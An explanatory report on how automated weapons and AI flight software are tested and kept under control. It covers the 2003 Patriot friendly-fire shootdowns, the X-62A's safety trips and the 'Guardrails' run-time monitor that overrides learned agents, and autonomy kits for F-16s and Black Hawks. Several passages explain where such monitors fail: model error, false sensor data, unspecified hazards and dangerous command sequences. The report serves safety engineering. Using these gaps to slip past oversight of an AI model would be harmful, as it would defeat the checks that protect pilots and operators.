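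In the next incident, on 24 or 25 March depending on the account, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an Iraqi one and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board describes the incident in one sentence, which omits how Patriot had classified the jet, whether the IFF worked and how long anyone had to react. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the battery on automatic, and that the software apparently recognised the F-16 as friendly, but StrategyPage names no source.

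In his last email home, US Navy pilot Lieutenant Nathan White listed Patriot missiles among his top concerns, according to UPI (2003). On 2 April, a Patriot missile shot down his F/A-18 near Karbala. Central Command found that two batteries had identified the jet as an incoming Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* (NBC News).

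Hawley's 2017 account is more detailed and differs slightly. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had told batteries to put their launchers on standby, so that the computer could stay in automatic mode without firing. Interference between radars then produced a false ballistic-missile track. *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars could create such "ghost tracks" when they were close together and following the same aircraft. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found White's jet while searching for the nonexistent missile.

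In this case the battalion could reach its batteries, and a working transponder might not have helped, because the computer was engaging a target that did not exist. Hawley does not say how long the operators had to decide. The standby order, itself a small retrofit, was meant to give people a second look, but the automatic system could still launch if they misunderstood one ambiguous word.

### What earlier tests had found

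Hawley wrote in 2007 that Patriot had misclassified tracks in a series of operational tests. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and warnings about it did not reach crew training or operating procedures. *Machine Failing* quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre making the same claim specifically about aircraft mistaken for anti-radiation missiles. Scharre also wrote the preface to Hawley's 2017 paper, so the two accounts may not be independent.

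The Defense Science Board's summary supports the narrower claim that the encrypted IFF system performed very poorly in Iraq and in many earlier training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Neither this summary nor the British one mentions tests in which Patriot misclassified tracks.

The 1996 plan called for testers to compare the upgraded system with the previous version and run regression tests on its existing functions. Soldiers would track live aircraft without firing, work through simulated attacks and fire two missiles at two targets. The main measures were the proportions of targets correctly evaluated and intercepted, and whether the battery survived simulated anti-radiation missile attacks. The proportion of correct evaluations is a poor measure of friendly-fire risk unless the sample includes friendly aircraft in realistic numbers. The plan listed crew performance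 as an "additional" issue rather than a critical one. *PATRIOT PAC-3 Missile System*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), records that the test was conducted successfully.

Failures to launch were the problems that got attention just before the war. DOT&E reported that PAC-3 finished its initial operational test without showing that it could fire missiles in quick succession. *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*, also from DOT&E, says that testers had only one simulator, so they could test only one battery at a time. The test therefore could not reproduce interference between neighbouring radars.

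### The dispute over cause

US Central Command attributed the Tornado's misidentification to its failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that a transponder reply would have prevented the engagement, but also listed the classification criteria, rules of engagement, training, missing communications links and airspace planning as contributory factors. Transponder failure is also a poor explanation for the Patriot's engagement of the F/A-18.

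The Army directed some of its criticism at the crews. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory about a "lack of vigilance". An Army board of inquiry criticised training built on rote drills. It also recommended that the officer who had readied the launchers be reprimanded for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered that hindsight. Crews had reacted quickly, engaged early and trusted the system, as they had learned to do.

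Hawley's explanation is automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on a machine's output that leads people to monitor it poorly and accept its recommendations too readily. It develops easily in a job that Vane described as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley traces the problem to designers who automated what they could and left the rest to the crew without checking that they could do it. *Machine Failing* traces it further back, to a purchasing process that involved soldiers only when the design was nearly finished. The paper draws heavily on Hawley, so it adds an argument more than new evidence. It also counts the F-16 incident, in which Patriot did not fire, and so puts friendly fire at 25 per cent of 12 Patriot engagements. Hawley's count of two in 11 American engagements, or 18 per cent, is better.

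The Defense Science Board put more weight on the number of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, so even very rare errors were likely to show up. The two shootdowns amount to one per 20,500 sorties. A system can therefore treat more than 99.99 per cent of friendly flights correctly while nearly a fifth of its engagements hit friendly aircraft. The rate per sortie is a crude measure because many sorties never came near a battery, but the large number of friendly flights did make such errors more likely to occur.

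Density explains why rare errors appeared, but not why nobody caught them. Better IFF, tighter criteria or a more patient crew might have prevented the Tornado shootdown. In the F/A-18 case, only the crew and its commanders could have stopped the false track from leading to a launch. Safety in both cases depended on people correcting the computer in time, and Hawley reports that the Army assumed they could do this without ever testing it.

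### What a test of crew and machine would need

Nobody could have settled the matter by flying aircraft past a battery. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below one in 20,500, testers would need about 61,000 friendly sorties without a single wrongful shot, which is more than the coalition flew in the war. They can make the problem manageable by splitting it up. For an accident like the Tornado's, the chance of a wrongful shot on a given flight is

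P(no IFF reply) × P(classified as a missile, given no reply) × P(crew fires, given that classification).

Maintenance records and airborne checks can be used to estimate the first term, and simulation can provide much of the data for the second. Estimating the third requires real crews, but far fewer trials. If crews faced 59 independent false alarms without a wrongful shot, that would put the third term below 5 per cent. In automatic mode, the third term becomes the chance that the crew fails to stop the computer from firing.

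The trials would have to reproduce operating conditions. A crew that expects a false alarm will look for one, so testers should hide a few in long, quiet watches with many friendly aircraft and an occasional real missile. *Machine Failing* describes flawed tests of Aegis, the US Navy's ship-based air defence system, in which crews could work out the direction, timing and type of attack in advance. Patriot's testers would also need several batteries with their radars running close together, a battalion headquarters giving orders, and deliberate faults such as dead transponders, missing codes and lost data links. The trials should also include changes of mode and launcher status, because one such change led to the loss of the F/A-18.

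Scoring has to count both attacks on friendly aircraft and failures to engage real threats, because a crew could avoid the first error by never firing. If crews approve engagements against false missile tracks as often as against real ones, their review adds delay without screening out errors. Hawley calls a test with poorly prepared crews "hollow", because nobody can tell whether a bad result comes from the equipment or the people. Using unusually expert crews is also a mistake, because their results would not apply to ordinary units.

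### Changes after 2003

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. That prevented further accidents but, in Hawley's view, effectively removed Patriot from combat. The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent to each engagement. Hawley describes it as a step back from full automation without the drawbacks of standby (*Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011).

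A larger software release, Post-Deployment Build 6, was meant to fix many of the faults found in Iraq. The Army tested it with a new battalion fire-control centre after a training period that ran into summer 2006. Hawley's team took part and reported that friendly-fire shootdowns, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The crews had not reached the required standard in training, and testers rewrote events to work around the crews' weaknesses. The Army's evaluators concluded that operating the new release required more skill than current training provided. Hawley says these human problems were mostly ignored in the request to release the software to units.

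*PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, a 2005 report by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), recommended making tests more realistic by adding one or two simulators, including friendly aircraft among the simulated targets, and testing during large exercises with many aircraft types. DOT&E later reported that a user test of a newer release, Post-Deployment Build 7, ran from May 2012 to January 2013 and ended with a second regression test.

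By 2017 the Army had added checks on engagement decisions and used incidents like those of 2003 to teach trainees to question the computer's classifications. That year, Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script and crews faced situations they had not trained for.

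## Machine-learned flight control on the X-62A test aircraft

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16D, rebuilt for research, that the US Air Force has used to test experimental AI flight software. Whereas the US Army relied on Patriot crews to catch the computer's mistakes in 2003, the X-62A uses older, simpler software to enforce limits on the jet's flight. The AI has control only while the jet stays within those limits. If the jet gets too close to one, the older software disconnects the AI and hands control to a pilot on board. Engineers have used this arrangement to fly programs whose reasoning nobody can fully inspect, and to change them between flights.

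### How a command reaches the control surfaces

The X-62A first flew in 1992 as the NF-16D, according to Casem (2021), in *NF-16D VISTA becomes X-62A*. The Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California used it to give students the feel of flying other aircraft. Its other name, VISTA, stands for Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft. Its computer calculates how another aircraft would respond to the pilot's stick movements and moves the F-16's control surfaces to reproduce that response. The modernisation that came with the new name in 2021 upgraded this simulation system and added the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS) software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft*.

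Because the X-62A VISTA can behave like a simulated aircraft, it can also accept commands from an AI agent, a program that reads the aircraft's state and selects the next command. Que Harris, Lockheed Martin's lead flight controls engineer for the X-62A, said that agents send commands "as if they were sending commands into the simulated model of VISTA", according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. Developers can therefore train an agent on the simulated model and load it into the jet using the same connections.

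*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes how commands reached the control surfaces in one experiment. SACS passed the aircraft's state to the experimental software, which returned a roll rate and a load factor (how many g the jet should pull). SACS converted the load factor into a pitch rate. Lower layers of software then worked out how far to move the elevator, ailerons and rudder, so the experimental software never moved them directly.

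*X-62A completes first successful VSS flight* (2022), from Calspan, which helps run the aircraft, explains that the simulation system works alongside the original flight control computer and that the safety pilot or the aircraft itself can disengage the system. The aircraft then flies as a baseline F-16 again.

### Safety trips and fast software changes

The automatic part of this protection is a set of safety trips that monitor more than 200 limits. Engineers proved them in the late 1990s and did not change them when they rebuilt the jet for AI, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controls, stabilises the jet and transfers control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that things still look bad for a moment after a trip, then slowly improve.

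Testers can change an agent quickly because of the trips. A change to flight-critical software would normally require regression tests before the next flight, because a new fault could destroy the aircraft. On the X-62A, most of the evidence that the jet will survive is about the trips, which respond to what the jet is doing regardless of which program caused it. Changing the agent doesn't change the trips, so that evidence still applies. AFRL quotes an official who said the team could fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly it again within hours "without encountering airworthiness or safety issues". Engineers could also swap one agent for another in minutes.

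Gray told The Air Current that all of these flights were rated "low risk", which in flight testing means no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying. The rating does not measure how well the agent flies.

The scope of the trips is somewhat unclear. The War Zone uses the term for a wider set of protections, including ones against mid-air collisions and improper weapons use. Some of these were probably newer rules for the agents rather than limits from the 1990s. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level*, the Pentagon's update lists collision avoidance, combat training rules and clear avenues of fire among the requirements that the team trained and tested agents to meet. If an agent follows a rule only because of its training, changing the agent invalidates the evidence that it follows the rule, and testers have to check again.

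### From simulated opponents to a crewed F-16

The best-known agents came from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began in 2019. Their developers used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries manoeuvres in simulation, receives a score, and adjusts itself to score higher, without anyone writing its tactics. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the agents trained in "billions" of simulated runs and consistently beat human pilots in simulation.

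However, those early simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. Agents could pull more g than the wings could withstand, an advantage no real pilot has, so the early wins are weak evidence about real air combat. Developers added structural limits before live flights began.

*Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied agents, describes how agents were prepared for flight. They ran first in detailed simulations and then on real aircraft hardware on the ground. To qualify for flight, an agent had to shoot down its opponent in more than 90 per cent of matches that it began on the offensive and lose fewer than 10 per cent of those it began on the defensive. The company also scored how smoothly the agent handled the controls and how accurately it aimed the gun.

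The first live flights took place from 1 to 16 December 2022. ACE and a separate AFRL programme on combat at longer range shared the 12 flights, and all the opponents were simulated. DARPA had planned to start with smaller aircraft, but skipped that stage because the X-62A was available. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) names EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory as organisations whose agents flew.

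The ACE team had made 21 test flights by September 2023. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period, or nearly 5,000 per flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 flights before the dogfights, but Kohler's official account includes the dogfights in the total.

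In September the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The team started with defensive set-ups for the X-62A's software agent, moved on to offensive ones and finished with the jets meeting nose to nose. This order makes sense for safety because the human pilot is behind when the agent is defending, and so has more control over how fast the gap closes. Much of that control passes to the software when the agent attacks.

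The jets came within about 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the speed as Mach 2, but 1,200 miles per hour is more likely the closing speed of two jets each flying at about 600. At that rate they would cover 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, which leaves a safety pilot almost no time to notice and correct a bad turn.

Later flights brought the aircraft closer together. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A as it manoeuvred within 1,000 feet of a crewed F-16 (Copp, 2024, *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*). The "knock-it-off" criteria that Shield AI gives for stopping an engagement set 1,000 feet as the minimum separation and 10,000 feet as the minimum altitude.

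### What officials disclosed about the results

Officials withheld the win-loss ratio between the AI and the human pilot for "national security reasons", according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said the purpose was to establish a way of testing such agents safely.

Several people have made looser claims about how the AI performed. Kendall said in December 2023 that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but DefenseScoop's report does not make clear whether he meant flights or simulations. Copp wrote that some versions were already beating human pilots, but gave no figures. Shield AI's co-founder Brandon Tseng told The War Zone that the company's agent won 99.9 per cent of its engagements. This is a maker's claim with no description of the opponents or conditions,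 so it cannot replace the missing flight results.

Kohler reports that during the dogfights, the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the AI, and Hefron said that pilots had not needed to take control in the earlier flights either. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports, citing DARPA's video, that the jet never violated human norms for safe flight. But officials did not disclose how often the automatic trips disengaged an agent. That number would be more informative about the agents than the lack of pilot interventions, because a pilot has little need to use the switch if a trip acts first.

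Even if all 21 flights passed without any intervention, the usual rule for zero events would exclude only intervention rates above about 13 per cent per flight. The rule also assumes that the flights repeated one test on one system, but engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily, so no single version can have much flight evidence.

Officials acknowledged differences between simulation and flight but did not give their size. DARPA reported "some differences" and no major issues after the first flights, and Hefron said in 2024 that gaps remained. Shield AI reports that pilots found its agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot and suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance. Engineers added the rule to the training, and the company says precision and safety improved at once. The problem seems to have been an omission in what the training rewarded more than an error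 in the simulated physics, so a more accurate flight model would not have fixed it.

### Replacing simulated inputs with a live sensor

The dogfights did not test finding the opponent, one of the hardest parts of air combat. The X-62A and the F-16 exchanged data directly throughout, as The War Zone's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI 'Brain'* explains. An enemy would not broadcast its position. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by an Air Force test pilot, also listed real sensors and non-cooperative adversaries among the things VISTA did not yet include.

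A 2025 project called Have Remy still used simulated threats. Test pilot students and Lockheed Martin trained agents to evade missiles in simplified simulations. They varied the conditions at random, hoping that real flight would fall within the range. At least five agents flew in about six live flights, according to Aerospace America. Most did what the crew expected. To turn left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose over, so the crew floated out of their seats in negative g. The participants agreed that the agents had made the transition from simulation to flight. They did not require every agent to escape, since escape was impossible in some scenarios.

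In April 2026, HAVE HEAT gave the agent a live sensor. The X-62A carried Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, which detects and tracks aircraft by their heat, and flew against a real T-38 jet trainer. It made 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). A live sensor can lose its target or report it late, and a passive infrared sensor measures direction much more directly than distance. The result is an advance on the dogfights because an agent that flies well with perfect data may fly badly with such data.

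The size of the advance is hard to judge. Lockheed Martin calls the intercepts successful, but neither the company nor the Air Force said how many the agent attempted, how close it had to get, or whether the T-38 tried to escape. Accounts also differ on what the agent did. The test wing's spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*) that humans had locked onto targets in earlier tests and that the AI now did so itself. Lockheed Martin says the pod tracks the T-38 and feeds data to the agent. Both accounts can be true if the agent selects a target and the pod follows it. Testers would still need to record the two steps separately, because an error in either could cause a missed intercept.

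Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, that put another company's agent on the jet and tested stricter safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators. The Air Force announced no measurements from the project. The X-62A is due to receive a radar next, and fuller tests are due to resume in early 2027. A separate project, VENOM, is turning six standard F-16s into autonomy testbeds.

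### The mathematics of run-time assurance

The safety trips are a blunt form of run-time assurance because the experiment stops when one acts. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, published by Singletary and three co-authors in March 2026, describes a monitor called Guardrails that takes control gradually and gives it back when the danger has passed. The monitor uses four quantities.

The safety function, h(x), measures how far the aircraft's current state x is inside a limit. For an altitude floor, it is the height above the floor. If there are several limits, Guardrails uses the smallest value of h(x) among them.

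As with Auto GCAS, a positive h is not enough, so the monitor also checks a backup manoeuvre, its fixed escape. Many times a second, the computer predicts what would happen if the escape began now and continued for T seconds. If x(θ) is the predicted state after θ seconds, the predicted margin is

h_I = min{ smallest h(x(θ)) for θ from 0 to T, h_b(x(T)) }

The first term is the closest the jet would come to breaking a limit during the escape. The second, h_b, checks whether the escape ends in a condition the jet can maintain. If h_I is zero or more, the escape still works.

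The last quantity is the blending parameter λ, which runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much of the final command comes from the backup:

command = (1 − λ) × requested command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−β × max(0, h_I))

With a large margin, λ is close to 0 and the pilot or agent has control. At zero margin, λ is 1 and the backup has control. The constant β sets how abruptly control shifts between them.

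Suppose a jet is descending at 100 m/s and is 200 m above the floor. Its backup manoeuvre is a pull-up with a net upward acceleration of 40 m/s², which the pilot feels as about 5 g. Stopping the descent takes 2.5 seconds and v²/2a = 100²/80 = 125 m, so the predicted margin is 75 m and the monitor has 0.75 seconds to act. If the pull-up starts one second later, the jet has dropped another 100 m and the margin is minus 25 m. λ is then 1 and the backup has full control, but the jet still goes 25 m through the floor.

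With an illustrative β of 0.02 per metre, λ at the 75 m margin is 0.22. If the agent commands 1 g and the backup commands 5 g, the jet pulls about 1.9 g and starts to level out before the monitor has taken over completely.

In the same example, the computed margin depends heavily on the computer's model of the jet. If the jet is heavier than the model specifies and achieves only 25 m/s², stopping takes 200 m. The true margin is then zero, but the computer still reports 75 m.

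If the model is right and the jet starts with a margin of zero or more, the blended command provably keeps the margin from going negative. The proof puts only mild mathematical conditions on the source of the requested commands. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier design, tested only in simulation, that looked for the safe command closest to the requested one. Its guarantee did not account for limits on how hard the aircraft can roll, pitch or accelerate. Guardrails accounts for these limits by checking a manoeuvre that stays within them. Unlike Auto GCAS, which takes over all at once, Guardrails also lets a pilot fly along a boundary for minutes at a time.

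### Fourteen attempts to break the limits

The manoeuvre flown on the X-62A was a level 180-degree turn rather than a pull-up. A single turn can keep the jet within several limits because it takes the jet away from a geofence (a virtual boundary around permitted airspace) while holding its height. In a level turn at speed V and bank angle φ, the radius is V²/(g tan φ) and the load is 1/cos φ. At 200 m/s and 60 degrees of bank, the radius is about 2.4 km and the load is 2 g. A jet heading straight at the geofence would need to start turning at least about 2.4 km away, plus the distance it covers while rolling.

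Guardrails completed all 14 test points in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. The flights tested a load limit of 0.2 to 4 g, a floor at 18,700 feet, a ceiling at 22,700 feet and a geofence, first separately and then in combination. The pilot tried to break these limits by pulling hard on the stick, pushing through the floor and banking towards the geofence. Because the floor was an imaginary line thousands of feet above the desert, a failure would have spoiled a data point without destroying the aircraft.

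Despite the perfect score, the jet exceeded the load limits by fractions of a g, because Guardrails limited the command and the real controls overshot it. The model treats the aircraft as a point mass, represents the control response as a simple lag, and leaves out wind and changes in airspeed. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin or using a better model of the controls. The jet also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, as control shifted rapidly between the pilot and the backup. Blending their control more strongly would reduce the bobbing but give the pilot less control near the limit.

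In all these tests, Guardrails supervised a human pilot. The paper presents the method as suitable for AI agents too, and the mathematics supports that, but the flights did not test it. A learned agent could behave differently near a limit. If it had trained without Guardrails, the jet would no longer respond to its commands as it had in training, and its corrections could make the bobbing worse. Testers could check this by repeating the same 14 points with an agent in control.

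### Limits of the guarantee

Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, said in 2024 that there was no civil or military pathway to certify machine-learned agents for flight-critical systems. Run-time assurance partly avoids this problem, because engineers can verify the monitor instead of the agent. It guarantees that the aircraft will stay within the stated limits, provided that the model is accurate enough, the sensors measure the aircraft's state correctly and the backup manoeuvre works. The guarantee is strong for load, altitude and a fixed boundary, and it holds no matter how often engineers change the agent.

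A monitor that enforces limits does not ensure good tactics. An agent can obey every limit and still lose the fight, waste fuel or fly in a way that no wingman can predict. Pilots noticed that Shield AI's agent closed too aggressively, but a monitor would not have intervened until the jets were about to get too close. Testing an agent's tactics still takes many engagements against varied opponents, and a new version needs new evidence.

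A monitor also cannot prevent a hazard that nobody specified. In some tests during the Guardrails flights, the jet lost speed rapidly while staying within every limit, because none of the limits concerned speed. A slow fighter turns badly and can stall. Singletary and colleagues propose new limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this, and list avoiding nearby aircraft as future work.

Engineers can look for such omissions before they build anything. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) does this for an imagined flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed jet. It analyzes how the network, the monitor and the crew could interact unsafely, and turns the results into design requirements. The test also includes safety trips and a human safety pilot who can take control at any time, in case the analysis has missed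 something.

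## Autonomy kits for standard F-16s and Black Hawk helicopters

Engineers had set up the X-62A to take commands from other software and proved its safety trips long before it carried an AI agent. An ordinary F-16 or army helicopter has no such equipment, so a kit that lets software fly it must include that equipment. The F-16 kit always flies with a pilot in the cockpit. Developers of kits for the Black Hawk, the US Army's main transport helicopter, want the aircraft to fly with nobody aboard, but much of its original approval relied on its crew.

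### Six F-16s and a switch

The F-16 kit comes from VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model), a joint Air Force and DARPA effort that grew out of the Air Combat Evolution programme. According to DARPA (2026), the kit connects to the jet's flight controls and mission systems, and the pilot flips a switch to give control to an AI agent or take it back. James Valpiani, by then a brigadier general managing the work at DARPA, said the team had automated the flight controls and sensors "without changing the jet's core software". King reports in *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* that the kit adds hardware, including an auto-throttle that lets the agent set engine thrust.

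From 2024, engineers ran the agents through simulated fights, first one against one and later two against two. They could repeat a scenario 1,000 times to study how the agent's decisions varied. King lists two further steps before ground testing: checking that the agent's software could communicate with the aircraft, and confirming in an F-16 simulator that no command could exceed the jet's flight envelope or the pilot's physical limits. Months of ground tests on the engines, kit and instruments preceded the first flight, according to the U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*.

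Modified F-16s began flying in June 2026 to check that everything still worked with the additions, and an agent took control in July. The pilot handled the take-off and the agent flew most of the flight (Svan, 2026). Svan counts six modified F-16s, but *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) describes only the first as having flown with the kit.

The programme ran late. The first three jets arrived at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in April 2024, and the Air Force hoped to have one ready for testing within 18 months. *VENOM F-16s Getting Closer to First Flight*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, put that date at October 2025. The first flight came eight months later, though the delay may be shorter than that because the forecast was for the start of testing and ground tests came first. DARPA and the Air Force did not explain the delay when they announced the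 flights, and did not give the number of flights, hours, faults or pilot takeovers. The public evidence therefore shows that the kit works in the air, but not how reliably.

In *F-16s to Be Modified for Autonomous Testing*, Brewer and King report that a squadron commander promised in 2024 that the jets would never "solely 'fly by itself' without a human component". The Air Force describes a test pilot flying solo, whereas the X-62A has two seats. The solo pilot has to watch the agent, run the test and act as the backup, so if the agent turns hard enough to make the pilot black out, nobody on board can take over. The simulator check on the pilot's physical limits is therefore as important as the check on the airframe's.

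### How code isolation saves retesting

Leaving the core software unchanged is a form of code isolation, which the Department of Defense recommends as a development practice. Engineers separate the software that keeps the aircraft safe from the rest, so that they can change one without having to retest the other.

On a shared computer, the separation needs several barriers. Memory protection stops one program from overwriting another's data. A fixed schedule gives each program its own processor time, so a program that hangs cannot use up the time that others need. Programs exchange messages only through a defined interface, which rejects any message that doesn't match the agreed format and range. Putting the new software on its own computer provides the first two barriers with almost no extra work, but the interface still needs careful design.

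Testers then try to break the interface by sending it invalid data, repeating, delaying or stopping messages, and crashing the new software while the aircraft is turning. If the safety-critical side handles everything the interface can pass, that evidence applies to every later agent, as with the X-62A's safety trips. Suppose regression tests of the flight controls take 30 flights and developers release 20 versions of an agent. Repeating the tests for every version would take 600 flights, but the first 30 would be enough if the flight controls were properly isolated from the agent.

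Keeping the same interface avoids less retesting when engineers change the F-16's control software instead of the agent. The jet may then respond differently to the same command, and an agent trained on the old response may fly worse. Earlier test results for the agent can therefore be out of date even if the interface hasn't changed.

### Faults that cross the barrier

An interface that checks commands one at a time can let through a dangerous sequence. Suppose it accepts any roll rate and load factor within the jet's limits, and the jet is flying level at 200 m/s, 1,200 metres above the ground. The agent rolls the jet upside down, which is within limits. It then pulls a steady 5 g, which is also within limits. From upside down, that pull takes the jet through a downward half-loop. At constant speed v and load factor n, the height lost is

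(v²/g) × ln[(n + 1)/(n − 1)]

or about 1,650 metres, which is 450 more than the jet has. Testing every sequence beforehand is hopeless. With 20 possible roll rates and 20 load factors there are 400 commands, and ten commands in a row can form about 10²⁶ sequences. Protection against this kind of error has to predict where the aircraft is going, as the run-time assurance on the X-62A did.

Isolating the agent from the safety software also doesn't protect against wrong sensor data, because both may read the same instrument. If a blocked probe reports an airspeed 50 knots too high, the agent lets the jet slow towards a stall, and the safety software that should prevent the stall uses the same false reading. The VENOM kit automates sensors as well as flight controls, which gives testers more inputs to falsify. They need to freeze, delay and bias each input in turn and watch how the agent and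 the safety software respond.

Separate programs can still share electricity, cooling and wiring. A short circuit in the kit could lower the voltage at a flight control computer, even if that computer's software is unchanged. Extra traffic on a data link could delay the messages it already carried. The original systems therefore need regression tests with the kit running at full load and with it failing.

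The switch has its own hazards. If a fault disconnects the agent and the pilot misses the warning, the aircraft may be left with neither in control. Unless the auto-throttle also moves the throttle lever, the lever may not match the engine's power setting when the pilot takes over. The 2024 plan described by Brewer and King let pilots start and stop individual algorithms. Four functions that can each be on or off give a pilot 16 combinations to keep track of, and the Patriot crews of 2003 had trouble with far fewer. Testers can interrupt the agent at bad moments, such as halfway through a hard turn, and measure how long the pilot takes to work out what the agent still controls.

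### The first Black Hawk with nobody aboard

DARPA's Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System (ALIAS) programme began more than ten years ago to develop a removable kit that would take over much of a crew's work in existing aircraft. Sikorsky, the Lockheed Martin company that makes the Black Hawk, developed its MATRIX autonomy software through the programme, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army soars into future with delivery of first autonomous-ready Black Hawk* (2026).

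Defense Daily reports that a MATRIX-equipped Black Hawk made its first flight without safety pilots in February 2022, after years of demonstrations. It ran its own pre-flight checks, started its engines and flew for 30 minutes, replanning its route around imaginary city buildings. Lockheed Martin's *Safe, Reliable, and Uninhabited* explains that simulated sensors supplied the view of those buildings. The flight was a real test of take-off, control and landing, since a serious error in any of them could have wrecked the helicopter, but it did not test whether real sensors could detect a building.

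That October, the helicopter flew three times at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona as part of an Army experiment. The pilots flew in, landed and got out, and the helicopter continued without them. It carried blood supplies for 83 miles, flew with a 2,600-pound load slung beneath it, accepted a new task in flight and rehearsed a casualty evacuation, according to AviationNews.eu's *Sikorsky and DARPA’s Autonomous Black Hawk® Flies Logistics and Rescue Missions* (2022). A slung load swings and pulls on the helicopter, so carrying one was a harder test of control than the imaginary city.

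Later demonstrations focused on how people command the helicopter. At a trade show in 2024, visitors watched it take mission commands from a tablet 300 miles away (Lockheed Martin, *Command an Autonomous Black Hawk Helicopter from 300 Miles Away*, 2024). In flights for the US Marine Corps, described in Lockheed Martin's *Demonstrating MATRIX Flight Autonomy to the U.S. Marine Corps*, pilots aboard changed the route to see whether the software would replan. They also assessed its landings in confined spaces and in brownout, when the rotor blows up so much dust that a pilot cannot see the ground.

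In an August 2025 exercise in Michigan, a soldier took charge of a pilot-optional Black Hawk after less than an hour of training. The helicopter flew about 115 km on its own during a supply run involving a Coast Guard boat on Lake Huron, according to Air Data News. It also dropped parachute loads, hovered while people attached cargo, and flew a mock medical evacuation directed by an untrained person aboard, as TWZ's *Pilot-Optional UH-60 Black Hawk Put To The Test In U.S. Military Exercise* reports. This is good evidence that routine orders are easy to give. But someone with an hour's training cannot take over a failing helicopter, and so cannot replace a safety pilot.

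Sikorsky's retrofit also changes more of the original aircraft than VENOM does. The F-16 already had electronic flight controls. For its first demonstrator, Sikorsky replaced the mechanical controls of an old UH-60A with a full-authority fly-by-wire system, according to Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky and DARPA Demonstrate Future Battlefield Logistics Missions with Autonomous Utility Helicopter* (2022). In such a system, a computer carries the pilot's commands to the rotors. A safety pilot who takes over from the autonomy software still depends on the new system, so testers have to prove it first.

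The Army received its own version, the H-60Mx, in March 2026. It also has fly-by-wire instead of mechanical controls. The Army planned to spend months testing control from the ground and missions the helicopter would fly on its own. It is using the aircraft to test a kit that it hopes to install across its hundreds of Black Hawks.

### Converting older Black Hawks

A separate Army project uses the UH-60L, an older model that the service is retiring in large numbers. Near Earth Autonomy, a Pittsburgh company, leads the $15 million effort with Honeywell. Near Earth's chief strategy officer argued in Flying's *Army Partners to Automate UH-60L Black Hawk* that the Army already has the trained people and spare parts to support these helicopters. According to FlightGlobal, the demonstrator, called the RUC-60, is privately owned. It is therefore a prototype for the Army's fleet and not yet part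 of it. Near Earth is developing the autonomy software for approval under existing aerospace standards, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Near Earth Autonomy, Honeywell Advance Unmanned Black Hawk for Contested Logistics*.

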